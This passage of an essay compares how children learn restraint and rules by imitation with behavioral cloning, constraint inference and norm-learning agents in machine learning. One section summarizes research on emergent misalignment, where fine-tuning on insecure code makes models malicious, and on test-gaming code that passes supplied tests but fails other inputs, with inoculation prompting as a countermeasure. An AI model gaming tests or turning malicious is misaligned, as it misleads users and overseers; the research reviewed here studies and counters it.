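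So restraint can spread by example. However, an adult had already forbidden the toys in these experiments, so the children did not have to infer the rule from the demonstrator's behavior. The demonstrator affected whether they followed a rule they already knew. That effect would be useful in a machine, but the analogy also implies that a machine will learn unstated limits by copying people.

### Waiting for a bigger reward

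Most later experiments used a different temptation, in which a child can have a small reward now or a larger one after a wait. In *Do as I do, not as I say* (Corriveau, Min and colleagues, 2016), 84 four- and five-year-olds watched a woman choose between taking one sticker at once and waiting for an experimenter to come back with two. She first said either that she should wait or that she shouldn't. In both cases she then sang a song for 30 seconds, and for another 30 she pushed the sticker away and looked elsewhere. Finally, she either waited until the experimenter returned or rang a bell and took one sticker. Each child then faced the same choice alone, for up to five minutes.

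Of the 42 children who had seen the demonstrator hold out, 32 (76 percent) also held out, compared with 23 (55 percent) of the 42 who had seen her give in. What she had said about waiting made no detectable difference, but with only 21 children in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Because every child saw a demonstration, the experiment also cannot show whether her success encouraged the children or her failure discouraged them.

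The children partly learned a technique. Half of those who had seen the woman succeed copied the singing or the pushing away, compared with one in six of those who had seen her fail, and children who copied either trick were more likely to hold out. The second group had just watched the tricks fail, so they had little reason to copy them. An adult sitting with the child had also explained the tricks aloud, for instance that the woman was singing to distract herself from the sticker. Most restraint comes without visible actions or a commentary. The tricks hardly carried over to a new situation. When an experimenter asked the children to wait before touching a box of toys, only six of them used a trick, all from the group that had seen the woman succeed.

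Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, tested whether children would follow the example of a group. An experimenter gave each of 90 three- and four-year-olds a green T-shirt and showed them photographs of other children in green and of children in orange. She told some participants that the green group had waited for a second marshmallow and the orange group had not, told others the reverse, and told the rest nothing about either group's behavior. Then she left each child alone with one marshmallow for up to 15 minutes.

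At least half of the children whose group had waited lasted the full 15 minutes. The median was 9.5 minutes for children whose group had not waited and 3 minutes for those who had heard nothing. Children whose group had waited resisted significantly longer than those who had heard nothing, but the difference between them and children whose group had not waited fell just short of significance. That difference was clearer in a second experiment with 87 children, where the medians were 15 and 5.8 minutes. It came from children who favored their own group when answering other questions, as one would expect if the group's example was responsible.

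Doebel and Munakata conclude that the group's behavior led children to wait more, not less. The evidence that it made some children wait longer is good, but the evidence that it did not make others give in sooner is weaker. Children who heard that the green group had not waited also heard that the orange group had, so they too had an example of restraint. And the children who had heard nothing gave in so quickly that a bad example could not have shortened the wait much.

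The group's example also affected what the children valued. In the second experiment, they heard about pairs of unfamiliar children, one of whom had waited for a larger reward. Children whose own group had waited preferred the waiting child 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the others. The unfamiliar children belonged to neither group, so loyalty does not explain the preference. The children whose group had waited seem to have decided that waiting is good, which is different from thinking that a child who doesn't wait has broken a rule.

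Waiting for a second marshmallow is also a different kind of restraint from observing a side constraint, because the child waits in order to get more marshmallows. A machine trained only to pursue a goal would do the same if it could plan far enough ahead, but it might have no reason to hold back when holding back would leave it with less.

### Taking what belongs to somebody else

Rules about other people's property come closer to testing restraint, because a child who follows them gives something up for someone else's benefit. But children don't always follow the rules they accept. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that young children endorse norms of fair sharing but often break them when they have something to share. This makes it harder to predict restraint from the protest experiments. A child loses nothing by telling a puppet that it is playing wrongly,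 and may be less strict when following the rule means giving up a sticker.

Misch and Dunham (2021), in *(Peer) Group influence on children's prosocial and antisocial behavior*, compared good and bad examples directly. An experimenter gave each child five stickers, showed them a box of stickers meant for children who had none, and explained that they could put stickers in or take some out. The child then watched videos of two people who each donated three of their five stickers, or who each took one from the box. Both people were from the child's own color group or both were from another. The child then chose what to do behind a screen, and most children believed nobody could see.

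The first experiment had 132 children and used videos of adults. Children gave an average of 2.55 stickers after watching adults donate. After watching two adults take stickers meant for children with none, they still gave an average of 1.07. It made no difference which group the adults belonged to.

The second experiment, with 164 children, used child demonstrators and added a comparison group that saw nobody act. The five- and six-year-olds gave about one sticker more than the comparison group after watching members of their own group donate, and about one fewer after watching members of their own group take, although the second difference was borderline. Watching members of the other group did not affect how many stickers they gave. The eight- and nine-year-olds gave about one sticker more after watching donors from either group, which was also a borderline result, but watching takers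 had no clear effect.

Misch and Dunham call the taking "stealing", but the experimenter had said that it was allowed. The older children had also watched other children do it, and they thought nobody was looking. If they still left the box alone, they were probably following a rule about other people's things that they already knew. They could not have learned that rule from the videos of the takers, and a policy cloned from those videos would learn to take stickers.

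Misch and Dunham describe a 2019 study by Wilks, Kirby and Nielsen in which four- and five-year-olds faithfully copied antisocial behavior by their own group, while seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to copy another group that behaved well. But the people in the study's videos also said that everyone in their group did it this way, so the younger children may have been following what they took to be a custom. In a 2016 study by Engelmann and colleagues, also described by Misch and Dunham, children could give a granola bar back to its hungry owner or join their peers in keeping it. Most (58 percent) did not go along with their peers, but a large minority did.

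In the later experiments with a comparison group, good examples had at least as much effect as bad ones, so Stein's results don't justify saying that children generally copy rule-breaking more readily than restraint. Their relative effect probably depends on the children's age and on what they would have done without any example. Bad examples can affect adults too. Chicago Booth's *Desire Dilemmas* reports that adults who watched other people give in to a desire found it harder to control a similar one, perhaps because it gave them an excuse. A learner that copies people will see both good and bad examples, and what it learns will depend partly on whom it watches.

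### Why an omission is hard to learn from

In all these experiments, the researchers made the restraint easy to notice. They put one attractive thing in front of the demonstrator, and somebody stated the rule or described the choice. Doebel and Munakata told the children about others waiting rather than showing them. Outside the laboratory, restraint is usually invisible. A clerk who arranges a meeting does perhaps a dozen things and leaves countless others undone, such as reading her colleagues' mail or standing on her desk. To learn a side constraint from her, an observer would have to know which of these other things she could have done, which would have helped, and which she deliberately avoided.

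A made-up example shows how much the evidence can vary. Suppose a program learns from records of this clerk, who could sometimes find a free hour faster by opening a colleague's mail. One hypothesis is that she is indifferent to this shortcut and takes it with probability p whenever it would help, each time independently. The other is that she never takes it. If she passes up n chances in a row, the second hypothesis predicts this with certainty, while the first gives it a probability of (1 − p)^n. The records therefore favor "never takes it" by a factor of

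1 / (1 − p)^n

Here are some values:

| Chance that an indifferent clerk takes the shortcut | No chances | 5 passed up | 20 passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 32 to 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| p = 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| p = 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If an indifferent clerk would take the shortcut half the time, five passed-up chances are fairly strong evidence, 32 to 1, that a clerk is not indifferent. If an indifferent clerk would take it only one time in ten, five passed-up chances are almost worthless, and it would take 33 to provide evidence that strong. If the clerk never had access to the mail, years of records would not help at all. They also would not help a program that cannot tell from them when she had a chance, because it could not count the chances she passed up.

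Strong evidence may also not be enough if the program starts with a low probability. If it initially gives "never takes it" a probability of 1 percent, evidence favoring it by 32 to 1 raises this only to 24 percent. A program that considered all the things the clerk has not done would have good reason to give most of them a low starting probability.

An added action is much easier to learn from than an omitted one. Suppose an adult with no reason to tap a lid would do so one time in a hundred. A single tap then favors "always taps" over "taps at random" by 100 to 1. The child sees the tap, so she does not need to imagine what else the adult might have done. This is a good reason to doubt that evidence of overimitation carries over to restraint, even if the same child is equally willing to follow rules to act and rules to refrain.

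The children in the forbidden-toy experiments had another advantage over the program: they could guess how tempting the toys were, because they wanted to play with them too. In terms of the example, they knew that p was high. A learner that does not know which shortcuts people find tempting cannot tell whether an omission is remarkable or trivial.

Even if the program inferred with certainty that the clerk never opens the mail, it could not determine whether she thinks opening it is forbidden, finds other people's mail tedious or is afraid that someone will check. As with the possible reasons for waiting at the ticket barrier, these explanations fit the records equally well. Algorithms that infer constraints from demonstrations face the same ambiguity. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would raise the probability of all the explanations together.

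Children's waiting is ambiguous in the same way. Neuroscience News' *Children Will Wait to Impress Others* reports that young children waited nearly twice as long for a larger reward if they thought their teacher would find out how long they waited. According to Kids and Youth, the children were three- and four-year-olds in China, and they also waited longer if they thought a classmate would find out.

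The clerk's reasons for not opening mail matter when circumstances change. If she is afraid of checks, she may start opening it when the checks stop. If she finds it tedious, she may still do it for an important enough meeting, and she probably won't mind if a colleague does it for her. If she thinks it is wrong, she is likely to object to the colleague doing it as well. Her objection would give an observer evidence of her reason that her own restraint could not, because fear or tedium could also explain the restraint.

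### Being told "no"

People often learn prohibitions from how others react when someone breaks a rule, rather than from watching others behave well. Partington and colleagues cite a study of conversations between parents and young children, which found that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly. When they do, they mostly say "no!" or "don't!"

A "no" solves much of the problem of omissions because it identifies one action among everything that people are not doing, at a moment when the action was clearly possible and somebody wanted to do it. The objection is also hard to mistake for a lack of interest, since the person who objects is usually not the person who wanted to act. One "no" can therefore be better evidence of a prohibition than a long period in which nobody did the thing.

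A child who hears "no!" as she reaches for a cake may wonder whether the rule covers this cake, all cakes or anything on the table. But people are quite good at working this out from a few examples. In the island experiment, adults and older children did so from four cases of rule-breaking, although nobody told them who was exempt. Partington and colleagues compare this to the way a child learns the word "dog" without anyone listing all the things that are not dogs.

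Participants could do this only because the experimenter had labeled each case as a breach. Without the label, they would have seen four islanders wearing ribbons and might reasonably have concluded that ribbons were normal there. The same behavior can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether anyone objects to it. Behavioral cloning treats an unlabeled breach as it would any other demonstration and learns to copy it.

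Words also help children keep a rule they already know. Barker and Munakata (2015), in *Time Isn't of the Essence*, found that children controlled their impulses better when reminded of their goal, but not when the experimenters merely made them pause. According to PsyPost, reminding children what not to do helped, while counting to ten might not. Misch and Dunham cite a 2015 study by Blake and colleagues in which asking children how much they thought they should share led them to donate significantly more. The children already had the norm, and the question made them more likely to act on it.

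Human writing is full of objections and reminders, while records of a clerk's clicks contain very few. A language model therefore has much better evidence about what people forbid than a policy cloned from the clicks alone. It might still fail to leave a colleague's mail alone, just as the children kept their stickers after saying that they should share them.

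## What behavioral cloning learns from a demonstration

A record of a clerk's clicks shows what she did, but not which of her actions were compulsory. Whether a policy trained on such records could still learn the difference depends partly on its training objective. In behavioral cloning, engineers look for the policy π that gives the smallest value of

Σ −log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all the demonstrated pairs of a situation s and an action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to a in s. Each term is a penalty that is zero when the policy gives the demonstrated action probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, write the same objective without the minus sign and maximize it.

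### Sixty taps in a hundred

Suppose 100 adults open the puzzle box and 60 of them tap the lid first. They all start in the same situation, so the policy has to give tapping a single probability, p. The average penalty is then

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is smallest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. Here are some values, using natural logarithms:

| Probability of tapping, p | Average penalty |
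|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |
| 1 | infinite |

The ideal clone therefore taps 60 percent of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of actions, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, cloning reproduces how often the demonstrators took each action in each situation. Engineers can also make a policy always take its most probable action. The clone would then tap every time, but only because the demonstrators tapped more often than not.

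The 60 adults might have tapped because tapping is required, in which case the other 40 forgot or broke the rule. They might also have tapped out of habit, or because they wrongly believed that it loosens the door. The records would be identical in each case, and so would the clone, which does not separately store why the adults tapped. A child can distinguish these cases and think that one should tap even though 40 adults did not, just as most people know that a road has a speed limit even when many drivers exceed it.

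Behavioral cloning also copies how often people refrain from an action. If clerks open a colleague's mail on 1 percent of the occasions when it would help, a perfect clone does the same, which means about 100 times in 10,000 such occasions. The clerks may regard leaving the mail unopened as a firm rule, but the clone learns only a low probability of opening it. The training objective does not constrain the policy in situations that never appear in the records.

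A network could still learn about norms. The clone matches frequencies in each situation, and a situation can include a lot of context. Suppose the recordings continue after somebody skips the tap, and the policy must also predict what the onlookers say. It will predict better if it can tell compulsory taps from habitual ones, because people object mainly when someone skips a compulsory one. Language models constantly have to make predictions like this, so a large network may represent norms because they help it predict. But it needs them to predict the rule-breaker as well as the person who objects, so representing a norm does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

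### Predicting the driver for the wrong reason

A clone can match its demonstrators in every recorded situation and still fail when it acts on its own. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When it drives, however, it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to use a pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives well.

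This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it. The error does not show up in the recordings because the driver does the braking in them. It appears once the policy's own actions determine its next inputs. Engineers call such a change in inputs between training and use distributional shift.

De Haan and colleagues use the car only as an illustration, and ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one policy extra information about the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. A second policy had the same kind of network and the same demonstrations, but not this information. Both policies predicted the demonstrator's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the policy with the extra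 information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never did. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the other policy but played worse.

In a 2019 driving study by Wang and colleagues, which used a realistic video game, a policy that could see the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that could not. But it needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other policy, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

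One way to find the true cause is to experiment. If somebody switches on the brake light and the driver does not react, the light was not her reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any combination of the available features, then tried different combinations and favored those that earned more reward. On the control tasks, a few dozen trials removed most of the disadvantage. Asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations also helped on those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

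This remedy would work less well for conventions. The children in Keupp's experiment saw the puppet ring the bell without turning the clock hand, and most of them still turned it on their next try. If engineers corrected a clone using only a reward for ringing the bell, the clone could stop turning the clock hand without losing any reward. To preserve the convention, they would have to include something else in the reward, such as other people's reactions.

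### Repeating the last action

Wen and colleagues studied a common form of causal confusion that they call the copycat problem. For example, a driver recorded at a red light brakes until it turns green, then accelerates. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action would match the recording at every moment except when the light changes, but in a real car it would keep braking and never leave the junction.

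They looked for this behavior in six simulated robots. The policies received the robot's joint positions at the current and previous time steps, which were enough to infer the previous action. In all six, the clone's next action was easier to predict from its last nine actions than the demonstrator's was from its own. For a hopping robot, the clone's prediction error was about an eighth of the demonstrator's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to perform worse, and some clones trained on a running robot never started to move.

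The earlier moment was still useful because it showed how fast the joints were moving. On five of the six robots, policies given both moments did better than policies given only one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained their network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one. This raised a walking robot's average score from 592 to 1,296, although the demonstrator scored 2,428. The method did not significantly improve policies that worked from images.

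More recent driving systems have a similar weakness. In ordinary traffic recordings, a car's last second of movement usually shows where it is going, so a planner can score well by extending the car's current path. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept that second of movement but changed the destination, so a car that had gone straight might now have to turn left. A cloned planner reached the destination in 51 percent of the original scenarios and 21 percent of the altered ones.

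That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the planner was not given the destination. It predicted six possible paths and followed the most likely one. When it followed the predicted path that came closest to the goal instead, it succeeded in 31 percent of the altered scenarios. The new routes' greater difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap.

Zhou, Shi and Li then tried to make the cloned planner better at reaching new destinations by adding reinforcement learning, with rewards for making progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The combined planner reached 50 percent of the altered destinations. However, collisions rose from 16 to 22 percent of scenarios, and departures from the road rose from 9 to 27 percent. They describe the combined method as safer, which these figures contradict. The cloned planner had fewer accidents partly because it got stuck in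 45 percent of the scenarios, compared with 1 percent for the combined planner. In a smaller test, making both penalties five times as large made the car leave the road less often but collide more often.

### When the movements no longer fit

Driving the same car to a new destination still requires familiar movements. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested robots that had to depart further from what they had seen. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, such as making tea with a tea bag, and then has to do it in its own scene. At the easiest level, the scene matches the video. At the second level, the objects are in different places, and at the third, the robot has a different object of the same kind, such as loose tea leaves. At the hardest level, there is no tea, so the robot has to mix matcha powder instead and can keep only the person's purpose.

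The table gives success rates for four policies on real robots. Engineers trained each policy on other tasks, then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. Human judges watched the results.

| Policy | Same scene | Objects moved | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
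| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Average performance falls by about a quarter from the third level to the fourth, which is the hardest. XSkill accounts for about two thirds of that fall and ACT does not get worse at all, so the paper's claim that performance "collapses" at the fourth level is too strong. In simulation, policies did worst at the third level and recovered at the fourth, which Zhou, Cai and colleagues attribute partly to the way they built the simulation. The third level also changed which arm the robot had to use, and at the fourth the robot could often handle the new object much like the old one.

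Many of the failures on real robots were also simple movement errors, such as closing the gripper too early. An unfamiliar object is harder to hold as well as harder to understand, so the results do not clearly separate the two problems. They do suggest the best policy on real robots depended heavily on being able to use the object as the person had.

The policies did use the video. When the researchers replaced it with a video of an unrelated task, Diffusion Policy's success rate in simulation fell from 67 percent to zero, while ACT's fell from 81 to 30 percent. ACT sometimes still did the right task, presumably because it could infer the task from the objects in front of it.

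In psychological terms, the hardest level calls for emulation. Children can emulate one part of a demonstration and copy another. Many children in Nielsen's experiment put aside the clumsy tool and opened the box with their hands, but still tapped it. A robot that learned conventions would similarly need to find a new way to make the drink while keeping whatever part of the procedure people consider obligatory. The Imitator Game tests whether the robot can find a new way, but doesn't separately test whether it keeps the obligatory part.

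### Why a child and a clone both tap

A child and a cloned policy may both tap the lid, but the clone taps because tapping was common in its data. It would copy a cough just as readily if the demonstrators had coughed as often. Children are more selective. In Want and Harris's study, they left out steps that the demonstrator had followed with "Oops". A clone could learn this only if its data included people leaving out a step after hearing "Oops".

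In Keupp's 2016 experiment, children often left out a step that would destroy somebody's property. Their concern for property must have come from outside the demonstration. A policy trained only on that demonstration would have learned to destroy the object.

On Lyons's causal account of overimitation, children make a different mistake about causes from the one a causally confused driving policy makes. The child misunderstands what the tap does to the box. The policy has learned to brake in response to something that didn't make the driver brake, and it can make this mistake without any belief about what braking does.

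The fifth step of the analogy is that machine imitation resembles the child's in the respects that matter. For a policy that starts with no other knowledge, the resemblance is mostly in the behavior. The cloning objective doesn't include the reasons that led children to drop a step or correct a puppet, and the records usually don't either.

### Inferring the limits instead of copying the actions

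Other methods try to infer a demonstrator's constraints explicitly. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, engineers supply a simple reward, such as one for arriving quickly, and an algorithm looks for constraints that would explain why the demonstrator did not earn a higher reward.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two bridges. The lower one is quicker, but a lion is standing on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator does not include the lion, so an agent trained there only to arrive quickly would take the lower bridge. An agent that noticed the expert's detour could conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing why.

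The mathematics comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people usually choose routes with a high reward, but not always. If C is a set of constraints, the probability of a permitted route ξ is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

R(ξ) is the reward for the route, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidden routes have probability zero. Each additional prohibition reduces Z(C), which makes the remaining routes more likely. The best explanation forbids the routes people would otherwise have been most likely to take, without forbidding any that they did take.

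Suppose there are three routes, and e^R is 6 for the short one, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the long one. Someone takes the middle route five times in a row.

| What the constraint forbids | Probability of each trip | Support from five trips, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 1 to 1 |
| The long route | 0.33 | 1.7 to 1 |
| The short route | 0.75 | 98 to 1 |
| Both other routes | 1.00 | 412 to 1 |

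As in the example of the clerk and the mail, passing up the tempting route is much better evidence of a constraint than passing up the unattractive one. The problem, shown in the last row, is that the constraint that fits best forbids everything the person did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit too little. Where to stop is a matter of judgment, because stopping later finds more real constraints but also more false ones.

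The method was tested on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, using a reward already estimated from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as blocked. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way anyway.

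Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden squares with a neural network so the method could handle continuous movement. They trained it on a simulated four-legged robot that stayed on one side of an invisible line, then applied the learned constraint to two other robots, one with a different body and goal and one with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert while respecting the line. Two comparison methods learned constraints that were far too broad. Robots trained with these never crossed the line, but they did their tasks worse than robots that ignored the line.

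This is closer to a side constraint than anything in a cloned policy. The limit is separate from the original robot's habits and still applies when another robot pursues another goal, somewhat as a child applies the rules of daxing to the puppet. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a rule from a physical obstacle or a danger such as a lion. Scobee and Sastry's example of a constrained car includes both a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². A better engine would remove the second limit but not the first, yet the algorithm would have no basis for treating them differently.

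Constraint inference also relies on two assumptions that seldom hold in an office. One is that engineers know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behavior, so these methods generally take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints. If a clerk avoids her colleagues' mail because it bores her, an algorithm that assumes she cares only about speed will wrongly infer a prohibition.

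Scobee and Sastry also require that nobody in the demonstrations breaks the constraint. If one clerk opens one message, the formula gives the whole set of records a probability of zero under a ban on opening mail, so the algorithm rejects the ban. A cloned policy would copy the lapse at the rate it occurred. A person who already accepted the rule would probably conclude that somebody had broken it.

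*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same two assumptions for the basic method. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still assumes a known reward, but uses a technique that can draw on several tasks. This should help, because someone who avoids the same place on the way to many destinations probably has a reason to. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, report policies that learned to satisfy several constraints of different types at once.

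Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, drop the assumption that engineers know the goal. Their system takes one to three demonstrations as input. An AI model trained on images and text generates possible explanations as short computer programs, which specify goals, the order of steps and constraints. A planner then estimates how sensible the demonstrator's behavior would have been if each explanation were true, and the model uses these scores to improve the explanations. In new scenes, the system's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of comparable planning systems after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

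In one task, the demonstrator puts utensils into a pot upright and in order of size. Nobody tells the robot about either condition. Neither is needed to get the utensils into the pot, so they resemble the useless steps in a puzzle-box experiment, but the inferred program includes both as requirements. The robot can then follow them with other utensils in another kitchen. The program does not specify whether the order is a household rule or one cook's preference, or whether the robot should object if someone else ignores it.

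### The same answers with a different request

A language model begins fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge about people, so it may learn much more from a set of examples than the examples contain. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as computer code with security flaws, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The training examples do not include such conversations, so the change must depend on what the model had already learned. One possibility is that the model associates writing unsafe code with being careless or malicious in general.

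How a model generalizes from examples also depends on their stated purpose. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier findings that insecure code causes less emergent misalignment when the training examples present it as educational, which gives the person asking an innocent reason to want it. The model learns to produce the same kind of code in both cases.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a training method. In the training examples, they include an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In a simple test, all the example answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." was added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from several kinds of fine-tuning.

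Their explanation follows from the cloning objective. Suppose a model has a 1 percent probability of choosing Spanish without an instruction to use it. The penalty for a Spanish example is then about 4.6, and training pushes the model hard towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 percent, the penalty is only about 0.1. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior, because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish.

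Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found results that fit this explanation. In one of their four settings, the training examples contained code that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs. Asking for this kind of code during training made the model less likely to write it later, without much loss of the intended skills. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training were also better at preventing it when used during training.

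Similarly, children in the clock-hand experiment saw the same actions but protested more when the adult had introduced them as a method. What children and language models learn from a demonstration depends on how someone presents it. But the model may not understand the instruction as permission, or regard the behavior as wrong without it. It could have learned to write bad code when asked to. These results also don't show whether a model would learn a rule better from an explanation than from examples, because inoculation prompts request a behavior and do not explain a rule against it.

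According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behavior in response to unrelated prompts. The paper's remedy uses a small number of clean examples, which show the desired behavior without the unwanted one in a variety of contexts. These examples show the model what to do when nobody has asked for the unwanted behavior, which the request alone does not. The remedy substantially reduced the unwanted behavior and preserved more of the desired behavior than ordinary inoculation did.

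## Tests of whether artificial agents learn a community's rules

A robot that copies how a cook arranges utensils cannot tell from copying alone whether the order is a rule. In a shared kitchen, it could watch what happens when someone uses a different order. Researchers have built simulated communities to test whether artificial agents can learn from this kind of evidence.

Most of these communities enforce silly rules, which are norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A human example is a rule about what color to wear to a funeral. Silly rules make good tests because an agent cannot infer them from what would cause harm, and researchers can invent ones that are unlikely to appear in any training text.

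### A taboo on harmless berries

The first of these simulations had a different purpose, to study how a society learns to enforce norms. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of twelve agents, with eight at a time gathering berries in a small grid world. The berries came in 24 colors and were worth 4 points each, but one color was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which color was poisonous.

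The agents could also fire a beam at one another. With each hit, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, eating a taboo berry changed how an agent looked to the others, and whoever then hit that agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. One set of populations had no taboo, a second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third had taboos on the poisonous berry and one harmless berry. All the agents learned from scratch by reinforcement learning.

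Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In populations with one, the agents first got better at punishing culprits and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Populations that had the silly rule as well as the useful taboo spent less time poisoned than those with only the useful one. Late in training they also ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They kept punishing accurately, while some populations with only the useful taboo went back to shooting innocent agents.

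The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), attributes the benefit to practice. To punish a violator, an agent has to notice it, get close and aim. A second taboo gives the agent more chances to learn these skills, which it can then use to enforce the useful rule. But every correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. In the 2020 version, the silly rule significantly raised a population's total score only in the middle stages of training.

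Silly rules may also help members of a group see whether anyone is still enforcing the rules. Köster and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others in which groups with silly rules that imposed little burden retained members better after confidence in enforcement fell. Serious violations may be rare, so frequent trivial ones give members more evidence about enforcement.

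The agents in the berry simulation obeyed the rules because other agents punished violations. They had no demonstrations to copy, and the programmers had supplied the rules, the marking of culprits and the reward for punishing them. An agent could learn to avoid the harmless berry because others shot it whenever it ate one. If the shooting stopped, the agent would have reason to start eating those berries again.

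In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, a reply to bifocal stance theory, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that such learning could also explain faithful copying. They say that in the right environment, both instrumental and ritual copying can emerge from trial and error, without deliberation. The berry simulation suggests that this environment might be one where a community penalizes every departure from its usual way of opening a box. An agent that learned from penalties would end up tapping the lid like everyone else. The tap would be compulsory before the agent had copied it, which is the reverse of step 3 of the analogy.

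Trial and error alone does not easily explain why three-year-olds enforced a rule after seeing a single action, but years of correction at home may have prepared them, as in Heyes's account.

### A debate with a hidden rule

Gillian Hadfield and other researchers use "normative competence" to mean the ability to infer from behavior and sanctions which rules a community enforces, and to act on those rules. Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested language models for this ability in *Reading the Room* (October 2026).

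In one test, a community of two agents answers difficult multiple-choice questions and discusses the reasoning. The community has a hidden rule about messages, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, starting with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "velmish" instead of "a". Each experiment in the main series uses one of 48 such rules. A newcomer joins without knowing the rule. If its latest message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, it receives only the words "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moves from watching the others to taking part.

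Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when they ran on a strong model, Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a "normative module", in which a model rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. The simplest of the four versions reads transcripts of the other agents' conversations and edits the message to match them. The other three write down what the rule seems to be before editing the message.

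With Google's Gemma 4 31B in the module, messages followed the rule an average of 69 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Rules that required a small addition, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were easiest to follow (61 percent), and rules that required using a word an exact number of times were hardest (17 percent). The simplest module did best on average, although it works without an explicit statement of the rule. Some differences were unrelated to norms. With the simplest module, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but a rule to begin them with "zorbax" only 2 percent.

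Wynn and colleagues then gave quirks (habits that nobody enforced) to individual members of the community. The better a module and its model followed the rule, the more they also copied the quirks. Many copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The module identified this rule, but wrote that every message must also include a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Its description also gave them made-up purposes, such as using stars to mark secondary points. The two modules designed to focus on sanctions copied the quirks somewhat less.

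This looks a lot like overimitation, but the researchers' instructions partly encouraged it. They told the simplest module to make messages "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and a quirk is one of those patterns. But they told another module to find the minimal rule that explained why the newcomer got no useful answer, so its mistakes are better evidence that the models confused habits with rules.

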